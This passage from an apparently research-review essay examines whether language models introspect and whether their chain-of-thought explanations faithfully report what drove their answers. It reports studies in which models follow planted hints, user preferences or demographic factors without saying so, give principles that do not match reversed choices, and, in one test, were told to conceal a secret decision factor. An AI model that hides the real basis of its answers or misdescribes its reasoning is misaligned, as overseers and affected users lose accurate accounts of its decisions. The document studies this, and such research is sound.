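The similarity scores are evidence that choosing and reporting are not completely separate, at least in the faithful Qwen3 models, because the two shared some of the same parts. But what they share could be a stored fact about Macbeth, which the model looks up both to choose and to report. It would be natural to call such a report grounded, since altering the fact would alter both the choice and the report, but odd to call it self-observation, because the model may be doing much the same thing as when it recalls that Macbeth was a Scottish king. Giving the preferences to fictional characters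 makes this reading tempting, although Plunkett and colleagues say that they have since found similar results when the model chooses for itself.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, turn this into a formal requirement. On their account, introspection in the strong sense needs both *privileged access*, meaning that the report depends on something the input alone does not reveal, and *second-order computation*, in which one part of the model represents something about another part's state. To show why accuracy is not enough, they imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number inside the network gets too large. The rule could be very reliable, but nothing in it represents the network's state as a state.

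They call Plunkett and colleagues' study the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. In their view, it handles privileged access well, because a model can't infer the random weights from the prompt or common sense, but it doesn't settle whether the second-order condition is met. They also point out that it tests lasting traits rather than what happens during a particular decision. This limits how far it can explain the 61 percent agreement that Freedman and Toni found, since a model could know its weights and still misidentify what drove a given choice.

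Other researchers define introspection differently. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), by Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald, objects to a "lightweight" definition from Comşa and Shanahan, under which any accurate report counts as introspection if the right causal process links it to the state it describes. Comşa and Shanahan's example is a model that worked out its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, from text it had just written. Anyone else who read the text could have done the same. Song and colleagues require a model's report to be more reliable than any an outsider could produce with the same amount of computation or less.

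The studies of instilled weights might fail that test. An outsider can estimate a model's weights by watching it choose, as the researchers do. Atkinson and colleagues needed only 16 decisions per character for their estimates, using the model's probability for each option, and they averaged 24 reports to get the stated weights for comparison. For someone who only wants to know a model's weights, asking it may be no less work than watching it. Reports would be more valuable where the choices are rare or hard to observe, but they are also harder to check in those cases.

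### Sceptical results from other tasks

Some well-known negative findings bear only indirectly on reports of decision weights because they concern other abilities. Singh and colleagues retested two methods that researchers had used to argue for introspection, but they did not retest the instilled weights.

In one kind of test, a model has to predict labels that come from its own activations. Ji-An and colleagues, for example, sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups by the model's internal response, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do this just as well from the words alone. When they based the labels on an arbitrary internal pattern unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. In a related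 test, models had to say whether their own knowledge or a false statement in the prompt influenced them more. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models' published scores.

Both tests failed because the question gave away the answer. Random weights prevent this, because nothing in the words "Gregor Samsa" and "washing machine" suggests that he likes noise. The criticism does apply to the native preferences, where the word "cereal" hints at much of the answer.

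The second method comes from Lindsey, who altered a model's activations to push it towards a concept and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations unchanged and instead used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injection in these trials too. They still could not distinguish an injection from interference through the prompt when each had its own answer option. They may have detected that something was unusual without detecting what it was. The test measures whether a model notices a momentary disturbance, so a model could fail it and still accurately describe its settled preferences.

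Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. They measured which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. The researchers found no such advantage after accounting for how similar the models were.

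Song and colleagues' measure credits a model with introspection only if it predicts itself better than a closely related model does. It would be informative to apply this demanding test to instilled weights. The original GPT-4o could not report the trained version's weights, but it had never learned them, so it was not a relative in the relevant sense. A second copy trained on the same 5,000 choices would be a better comparison. It would probably report the first copy's weights about as well as the first did, and by this measure neither would have shown any introspection. That result would be hard to interpret, though, because two copies with the same preferences would give the same reports even if each consulted its own preferences, and so neither would have an advantage in predicting itself.

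Other studies have found that models can predict some of their own outputs. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2025) found that models trained to do this predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, though only on simple tasks. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) reports a similar advantage without special training, on tasks such as naming a word the model is about to write. A model can make such predictions by starting to compute its answer and reading off the result, which shows what it will do but not which attributes will make it do so.

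*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* may be the closest test to the instilled-weights experiment, since it also trains models on tasks and then asks them how they do them. The models had trouble describing what they had learned from chess puzzles, a grid game, two-step lookups and list sorting. A chess move isn't based on a short list of numbers, whereas five weights on five named attributes are about as easy to put into words as the basis of a decision can be. The success with Macbeth's condos is therefore probably close to the best we can expect from models of that generation.

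## Changing one detail and checking whether the reasoning mentions it

Training a model on random preferences gives researchers a known cause to compare with the model's own account, but changing one detail in a question takes less work. For example, a researcher takes a loan application, writes a second copy that differs only in the applicant's religion, and gives the model each copy in a separate conversation. If the model approves one and rejects the other, religion may have made the difference, and the researcher can check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

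The usual score is the verbalization rate, which is how often the reasoning mentions the changed detail. A low rate is evidence of unfaithfulness only if the detail influenced the decisions in question, and researchers often have weaker evidence for that influence than for the omission.

### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version of this test. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, with the options in the examples reordered so that the answer was always "(A)". The models often followed this pattern to a wrong answer and wrote reasoning supporting it, without mentioning the pattern. Across 13 tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to models trained to reason at length and found that these models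 also did not mention hints they had used.

The result depends on which text the researchers check. Using a keyword search, *Lie to Me* (2026) found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the thinking text but only 28.6 percent of the visible answers. A user who sees only the answer would miss most of these acknowledgments. A keyword can appear in reasoning that rejects the hint, so neither figure shows how often the models gave the hint as a reason for their answer.

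Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that omits a hint can still be faithful in what it does include. They gave three small models hints in the form of an answer attributed to a Stanford professor, an answer in the prompt's metadata, or black squares beside the right options. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning omitted it at least 80 percent of the time. They then took the cases where the hint was omitted and replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings, and 60 percent in one. The reasoning had therefore helped produce those answers, even though it left out the hint.

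Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question, kept those that followed the hint, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention it. For the professor's hint, this chance reached nearly 90 percent with 16 responses from Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50 percent for the two Llama models. Extra samples hardly helped with the other two kinds of hint. They take the increase as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each response has a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will mention it 89 percent of the time. Gemma can evidently mention the professor, but a user who reads only one response may still usually see no mention of the hint.

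A hint could shape the reasoning without appearing in it by making the model more likely to recall facts that favour the suggested option. *Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes this slight bias, which builds up over many sentences, from a single illogical step that the model would reject without the hint. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps the model with memory and planning, rather than as an account of everything that influenced it. On that view, reasoning that omits a hint can still be very informative about how the model worked through a problem. It is much less useful for finding out whether the hint mattered.

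### Preferences in a message or a tool's reply

A hint about the right answer is rather artificial. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, studied a cue that assistants often see in practice, evidence of what the user would like to hear. One of their scenarios is a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Along with the scenario, the model sees either an explicit summary of the user's preference or implicit evidence for it, such as emails or browsing history. The same text appears either in the user's message or in a tool's reply.

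They tested 15 open models, from 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 5,000 such prompts. They measured how often the answer took the user's side and, among those answers, how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the response. The second measure is a strict form of verbalization rate, because a passing mention of the user's politics does not count. A third measure, *unverbalized adoption*, is the share of all answers that took the user's side without such an explicit decision in the reasoning. If half the answers take the user's side and the reasoning includes the decision in 40 percent of those, unverbalized adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent.

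All 15 models stated the decision more often when the preference was explicit than when it was implicit. They also stated it more often when the preference came in the user's message than when it came in a tool reply, by 8 to 77 percentage points. With tool replies, models adopted the preference without saying so 3 to 21 points more often. Implicit evidence was also less clear, but explicit evidence kept an advantage of 13 or 14 points after adjusting for clarity on the 11 models with clarity ratings.

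Simple remedies had mixed results. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in unverbalized adoption between message and tool for seven models and widened it for four. In the Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because unverbalized adoption rose for preferences in the user's message, so the smaller gap was hardly an improvement. More reasoning reduced unverbalized adoption in both GPT-OSS models but made little difference in two of the largest models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling.

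The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to score how much each response was tailored to the user. It scored responses that followed the preference above those that did not 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer raised this figure by only 1 or 2 points when the preference was in the message, and did not detectably raise it when the preference came from a tool.

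A model can take the user's side without being influenced by the user's preference. Each scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that always took the same side would agree with the user half the time. Agreement averaged between 43 and 58 percent in the four conditions. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the cue. But a model that hedges on one run may take a position on the next, so some of the cases in which a model adopted the cue without mentioning it are probably coincidence. If tool replies influence models less than messages do, a larger share of the agreement with them will be coincidence and there will be less influence for the model to mention, which could explain part of the gap between messages and tool replies.

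### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unmentioned influences without planting a cue. They asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y bigger than X?" The correct answer to one question has to be Yes and to the other No.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered in 198 of 200 tries that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its reasoning correctly compared their hemispheres. Yet it also answered in 126 of 200 tries that the salt flat is not south of the river, often with the reasoning that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

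The study covered 4,834 pairs of questions about 29 sets of facts, mostly involving obscure books, films, people and places, with ten responses to each question. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful when it met three conditions:

- accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points
- across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 points
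- the question with lower accuracy was the one whose right answer went against that lean

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (before instruction training) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
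| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2 to 19.6 percent, which fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. One researcher then checked a sample of the remaining pairs and judged about 2 percent ambiguous (95 percent interval 0.9 to 4.3). Nine of the 16 rates in the table are below 2 percent, so ambiguity could account for all nine, but only if the models' errors tended to fall on the ambiguous pairs. It could explain only a small part of the rate for GPT-4o-mini. The very low rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 1,024 thinking tokens partly reflects caution. On 27 percent of questions, at least one of its ten tries produced no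 clear answer, compared with 6.5 percent when it could think for longer.

Most of the inconsistency is a stable response to particular questions rather than a result of guessing. A model that guessed No 60 percent of the time would give at least 15 Noes in 20 responses, enough to count as unfaithful, on about 13 percent of pairs. That is close to GPT-4o-mini's rate. With only five responses per question, the guessing model's rate would rise to about 17 percent, because small samples vary more. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with five responses, the rates they measured moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. They also collected 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, and on average 76 percent of the unfaithful pairs met the criteria again.

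It is less clear that the reasoning misdescribes how the model reached its answer. In about half of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, only the facts changed, as when the model gave two release dates for the same film. The reversed wording may have led the model to recall a different date, just as Qwen3-32B gave different lengths for the river Breg in different prompts. The reasoning would then accurately describe how the model reached its answer, even though its recall was unreliable. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues find it suspicious that the model has the right fact for one question and a wrong one for the other, but they selected pairs with very different accuracy, which largely guarantees this pattern. The better evidence comes from the 18 percent of pairs in the typical model where only the argument changed.

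### Searching for factors automatically

A researcher who plants a cue has to think of it first. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that step and applied it to three tasks: choosing candidates to interview for a software job (1,336 applications), approving loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admitting students to university (1,500 synthetic applications). They tested seven models, all since overtaken by newer ones: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B).

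For each task, OpenAI's o3 read 30 applications without seeing any decisions and suggested factors that might sway a biased judge. For loans it suggested 256 factors, and 152 remained after automated checks removed duplicates and factors that were hard to vary without changing something else. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote two versions of each application, one with more of a given factor and one with less. The model under test judged each version once, starting with about 200 pairs and continuing until the result was clear or the applications ran out.

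The method looks only for influences that the reasoning leaves out, so it drops a factor if the reasoning cites it more than 30 percent of the time. It checks this first on the original applications and then on the pairs in which the decision flipped. GPT-5-mini judged whether each response cited the factor. Merely repeating the applicant's religion did not count as citing it, but dismissing religion as irrelevant did. On a sample of 100 responses, GPT-5-mini agreed with the human verdict 84 percent of the time, and in most of the disagreements it found a citation where people saw none.

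The remaining factors went through McNemar's test, which uses only the flipped pairs. If a factor makes no difference, flips should go in each direction about equally often, like heads and tails. The test statistic is

(a − b)² / (a + b)

where a and b are the numbers of flips in the two directions. A larger value means that the imbalance is harder to explain by chance. Each model faced dozens of these tests, so the researchers divided the usual 5 percent significance level by the number of factors.

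### What the search found

The study reports 52 unverbalized biases across the seven models. The average effect was 3.4 percentage points and the largest was 6.0. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race or ethnicity effects favoured minorities. The study also found factors that earlier studies of these tasks had not covered, including Spanish fluency, correct English and a formal tone.

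In the study's main example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions. When changing the religion flipped the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion 12.4 percent of the time. In one case where the decision flipped, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one version of the application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

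The published 95 percent intervals include zero for 17 of the 52 effects, even though all 52 passed a strict test, because the interval formula treats the two paired versions as unrelated samples. For religion, the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, while one that uses the pairing would run from roughly 2.2 to 5.2. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues also call their effect sizes lower bounds because the strict test misses weak effects. Missing weak effects makes the list incomplete, but the estimated effects on the list are probably exaggerated, since a factor is more likely to pass the test when chance has inflated its estimate.

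Excluding Grok, the study covered 1,926 combinations of factor, model and task. The two filters removed 81 percent of them because the model had cited the factor, and another 17 percent had no significant effect. Only 49, or 2.5 percent, counted as unverbalized biases. Because the filters came before the significance test, many of the factors the models cited may have had no influence on the decision, so the 81 percent should not all be counted as honest disclosures.

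A high verbalization rate can be misleading, as Grok 4.1 Fast shows. The study describes Grok as the most transparent model, and it cited one race-related factor in its reasoning on 67.5 percent of the original applications, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. But Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, which counts as a citation whether or not that claim is true. Of 30 factors that qualified as unverbalized biases in other models, 17 had no significant effect on Grok's decisions, and only 10 were ruled out because Grok cited them.

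Models may be more likely to mention a factor when its effect is large. In an additional experiment on hiring, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, and the reasoning mentioned it 79 percent of the time. In the loan task, the effect of good English on three models was only 2 to 5 points, and in the published example from Gemma 3 12B, the reasoning mentioned it in 1.0 percent of flips. Part of the difference may also be that language skills are an obvious topic in a hiring decision.

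The researchers also tested their method on hidden biases they had created. They told Gemma 3 27B to approve or reject loans according to a secret factor without mentioning that factor in its reasoning, and the method detected 34 of 40 such biases. They told the model to follow the factor every time, so the test is weak evidence about how well the method finds biases of only 3 or 4 points.

### Flips that the factor did not cause

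Suppose a model judges 2,500 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. It approves only the applicant from the minority religion in 200 pairs and only the other applicant in 108. The minority religion therefore gets 92 more approvals, a difference equal to 3.7 percent of all pairs. The model's reasoning cites religion in about 38 (12.4 percent) of the 308 pairs with different decisions. In the other 270, religion seems to have influenced the decisions without being mentioned.

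Suppose that belonging to a minority religion can only help an applicant. The 108 flips in the other direction must then come from something else, such as randomness in the model's output. Randomness should produce about as many flips in favour of the minority applicant, so it also accounts for roughly 108 of the 200. That leaves 92 flips caused by religion, or 29.9 percent of all 308. A model that cited religion only in the cases where religion changed the decision, and in all of them, would have a verbalization rate of 29.9 percent. The study would still report an unverbalized bias, because that rate is below its 30 percent limit.

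Some decisions in the study may have flipped because of random sampling rather than the changed detail. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, at which a model can respond differently to the same prompt. They fixed the random seed, but this does not make randomness affect two different prompts in the same way. They also collected only one response per version, so we can't tell how often the decision would have flipped with no change to the application. Between 5 and 20 percent of pairs flipped, but the net effects were only 1.5 to 6.0 percent, so many flips must have cancelled each other out.

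The published results are enough to estimate the number of flips. For religion, the p-value is about 9 in 10 million, which corresponds to a McNemar statistic of 24.1. The net effect was 92.5 approvals, so the number of flips must have been about 92.5² / 24.1, or 355. The same calculation works for the other five examples the study describes in detail.

| Factor favoured | Model and task | Net effect | Estimated flips | Flips the factor must explain | Flips in which the reasoning cites it |
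|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 points | 350 | 26% | 12.4% |
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | 4.3 points | 210 | 27% | 10.9% |
| Correct English | Gemma 3 12B, loans | 3.5 points | 220 | 35% | 1.0% |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 points | 130 | 51% | 2.4% |
| Fluent Spanish | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 points | 90 | 53% | 11.8% |
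| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 points | 150 | 60% | 1.7% |

Religion is the weakest of the six examples. A model that disclosed religion whenever it tipped the decision would cite it in only about a quarter of the flips, and Claude cited it nearly half that often. The evidence of omission is much stronger for ethnicity, which must explain about 60 percent of the flips but was cited in only 1.7 percent. The reasoning also seems to omit the influence of correct English, for which the corresponding figures are 35 percent and 1.0 percent.

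These shares are minimums. If a minority religion helps some applicants and harms others, it could have caused flips in both directions. It could also slightly influence every decision but change only a few. In that case, whether reasoning that doesn't mention religion is unfaithful depends on what an explanation has to include. If it must list everything that made approval slightly more or less likely, the reasoning is incomplete in nearly all 2,500 pairs. If it only has to include factors that changed the decision, the reasoning is incomplete in about 90 at most. The second standard seems more reasonable, since a readable explanation cannot list every small influence. But it is hard for a model to meet, because the model is given only one version of the application and may be unable to tell what it would have decided on the other.

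### Random variation and sensitivity to wording

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object more generally to judging explanations by altering the input. A model may give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, and even a missing comma can change its answer. They add that edited text may be unnatural or contain accidental patterns that the model responds to. A changed decision is therefore weak evidence that the intended edit caused it.

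Using a large number of pairs largely answers the first part of this objection when measuring a factor's net effect. Random variation should favour neither version, so it mostly cancels out over 2,500 applications. It still affects the verbalization rate, because each random flip adds a case in which the factor had no influence for the model to report. Asking each question several times, as Zhou and colleagues did, solves this problem but takes many more responses.

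Sensitivity to wording is harder to rule out, because it can consistently favour one version. In the study's example of formal tone, the casual applicant wants a loan for a holiday to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal applicant wants to take the family on holiday. A loan officer could reasonably care about that difference, so a model that discussed the loan's purpose without mentioning tone might be giving a faithful account of its reasoning.

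Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested part of this by having GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the job applications three times for each of nine factors. They set the temperature of Gemma 3 12B, the model under test, to zero to remove nearly all randomness from its responses. Each factor's effect had the same direction in all three rewrites, although the size of the gender effect, for example, ranged from 0.2 to 2.0 points. The direction of the effects therefore does not depend on a single choice of wording, but a tendency of GPT-4.1-mini, such as making the favoured version more appealing in other ways, would affect all three rewrites.

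A better check is to compare the edit with a control edit of the same kind, such as adding a different language. Adding fluency in Spanish to job applications raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points across four models, while adding French or German changed it by between −2.5 and +2.0 points. This suggests that Spanish itself mattered, not just the extra line about languages. The evidence is preliminary, because each test used only 200 pairs and adding Mandarin had an effect of 5.5 points in one model.

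Researchers could also test more fairly whether the reasoning omits details that matter by separating the flips by direction. In the invented example, the reasoning cites religion in about 38 of 308 flips. If all 38 are among the 200 that favour the minority applicant, the citation rate is 19 percent in that direction and zero in the other, which suggests that the model tends to cite religion when it affects the decision. If the rate is 12.4 percent in both directions, the model's remarks about religion probably have little to do with whether religion changed the decision.

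## Whether explanations help predict further choices

Another kind of test measures how much an explanation helps a reader, which a list of its omissions does little to show. An observer sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts how the same model will answer a related question. In a second condition, the observer also reads the model's explanation of its first answer. If the explanation describes what the model based its answer on, the observer should predict better with it.

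*Simulatability gain* is the difference between the two accuracies:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

An observer who is already right 95 percent of the time can gain at most 5 points, so researchers also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = gain / (100% − accuracy without the explanation)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, the gain is 10 of the 30 points needed for perfect prediction, so the normalized gain is 33 percent. A negative value means the observer predicted less accurately after reading the explanation.

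*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier version of the test, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions and explained their answers. People then used the explanations to predict the models' answers to follow-up questions. For example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said pork belly is not hard to find. People's predictions were right 77 to 84 percent of the time. The study didn't test how many they would have got right from the answer alone, and the score covers only follow-up questions that the explanation seemed to settle, a little over half of those generated. Explanations that people rated as more plausible were no better for prediction, which supports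 Jacovi and Goldberg's case for treating plausibility and faithfulness as separate qualities.

### Eighteen models and seven datasets

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) added the missing condition and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six of its seven datasets are tables of records, from which the models predicted heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, whether an employee would leave, and whether a bank customer would open a deposit account. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups.

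The researchers drew 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, 7,000 in all. In the six tabular datasets, the two cases in a pair are both real records and differ in one or two features. Using real records avoids the impossible cases that editing one feature at a time can create, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Five language models, four of them also among the 18 being tested, acted as observers, and the researchers averaged their results. The last column of the table gives the share of follow-up questions that all five observers got wrong despite having the explanation.

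| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
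| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped predict the models' further choices, with normalized gains from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The gain rose steadily with model size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models. Longer reasoning made no reliable difference for GPT-5.2 and only a small one for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

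No observer could reach a normalized gain of 100 percent, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently. To find the highest possible gain, the researchers asked two models the follow-up questions many times and calculated the score of a hypothetical observer who always predicts the model's most common answer. This maximum was 77.8 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations therefore produced about 46 percent of the possible improvement for Qwen and 38 percent for Gemma. Inconsistent answers account for less than half of the shortfall from 100 percent.

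### What the observers learned

Without an explanation, the observers predicted too often that the model would change its answer, and correcting this error accounted for much of the gain. When the model had given the same answer to both questions, they predicted a different answer 17 to 39 percent of the time without an explanation, depending on the observer, and 12 to 20 percent of the time with one.

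The size of this correction can be estimated roughly by assuming that the model's answer stayed the same in half of the pairs, which is probably too low for cases that differ in one or two features. With Qwen3-32B as the observer, the error on that half fell by 18.4 points, which would add 9.2 points to its overall accuracy, out of a total gain of 11.9. The same calculation accounts for more than half of the gain for each of the other four observers. If three-quarters of the answers stayed the same, Qwen3-32B must have become about 8 points worse at spotting the answers that did change.

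So the explanations seem to have helped mostly by showing that a small difference would not matter. Mayne and colleagues count this in the explanations' favour because it corrected a mistake. It is information about the model, but a loan applicant who wants to know what would reverse a decision needs to know which differences do matter. The overall gain is weaker evidence that explanations identify those differences.

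The gain also depends on which model reads the explanation. The two strongest observers, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, were right 78 and 79 percent of the time without explanations and gained about 5 points from them, while the other three gained 11 or 12. The normalized gains also differ, at about 24 and 23 percent for the two strongest observers and 33 to 36 percent for the others. A normalized gain of 35 percent therefore depends partly on which observers were used. Better observers might gain less because they already predict well without explanations, or more because they pick up more from the text.

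Explanations also help less when the related cases differ more from the original. The normalized gain for Qwen 3 32B was lower when the researchers allowed up to five features to differ than when they allowed only one. An explanation of why one patient seems to have heart disease is naturally less useful for predicting the model's choice about a patient who differs in age, sex, blood pressure and type of chest pain.

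### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. Across the ten models for which they report it, the rate ranged from 5.8 to 15.1 percent and was highest for the smallest models. The term is a little too strong, because the definition does not require that any observer would have predicted correctly without the explanation. Some of these errors may also reflect a model's inconsistency. By the ceiling calculation, about 6.4 percent of Qwen 3 32B's answers differed from its own most common answer, and an observer could mispredict those even after reading a perfect explanation. That model's highly misleading rate was 7.4 percent. For Gemma 3 27B, however, the rate was 6.2 percent and only about 2.6 percent of answers differed in this way, so inconsistency can't explain most of its highly misleading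 explanations.

In one of the moral dilemmas, two models gave misleading explanations. A car carrying four men can continue into a barrier, killing them, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar reason and made the same reversal, so both models spared the women each time.

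Only gender differed between the two versions, and neither model's stated principle can account for both of its choices. But each model answered each version only once. On another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked a case arbitrarily because the instructions required a choice. If it was also choosing more or less at random here, the reversal would not show a preference for saving women, though its explanation would still be misleading because it gave a principle instead of admitting indifference. Asking each version twenty times would distinguish a preference from random choice.

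Explanations helped least on these dilemmas, with an average normalized gain of 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for diabetes. All four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative gains. Reading Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the observers considerably worse at predicting its choices, with a gain of −30.4 percent (95 percent interval −44.9 to −17.4). A separate test on questions about social stereotypes also produced small gains, 9.4 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The diabetes records have the fewest features of the six tables, so part of the difference may come from having less to explain. Still, an average over seven datasets is a poor guide to how far a user can rely on a model's explanation of a moral choice.

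The researchers found little sign that models were hiding the influence of sensitive characteristics elsewhere. In the income predictions, all five observers were wrong about 1.6 times as often when the two people differed in education as when they didn't, but differences in race, sex and age barely changed this rate. Individual cases can look worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white, never-married executive, mainly because of her occupation, and a low one for a Black, divorced executive who was otherwise identical. Its explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, but because the two women differed in both, we can't tell from this pair which one mattered.

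### Explanations written by other models

An explanation could help an observer predict a model's further choices even if it came from another source. For example, anyone might say that a new, badly paid employee is likely to leave, and this would help to predict the choices of any model that shares the view. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. They used the three best models in each family.

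| Family | Normalized gain, own explanations | Normalized gain, other models' explanations | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

Explanations from other models provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. That share requires no access to the model that made the choice, and presumably comes from what capable models would generally say about such a case. Because starting accuracy was about 72 percent, the remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points amount to roughly one extra correct prediction in every 100.

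That remainder is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and one example shows how it can arise. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her having been there less than two years, while Claude emphasised that her pay and position were low for someone of her age and education. The employee in the follow-up case had a longer tenure and a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude that she would leave. All five observers correctly predicted each model's second answer when they had that model's explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other model's.

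Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Their results cannot be fully explained by the simpler possibility that a model's explanation just summarises the chain of thought it wrote before answering, which other models never saw. The Gemma 3 models write no separate chain of thought, yet their explanations still had an advantage over other models' explanations. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 also had an advantage of 8.9 points over explanations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (interval 4.5 to 13.2).

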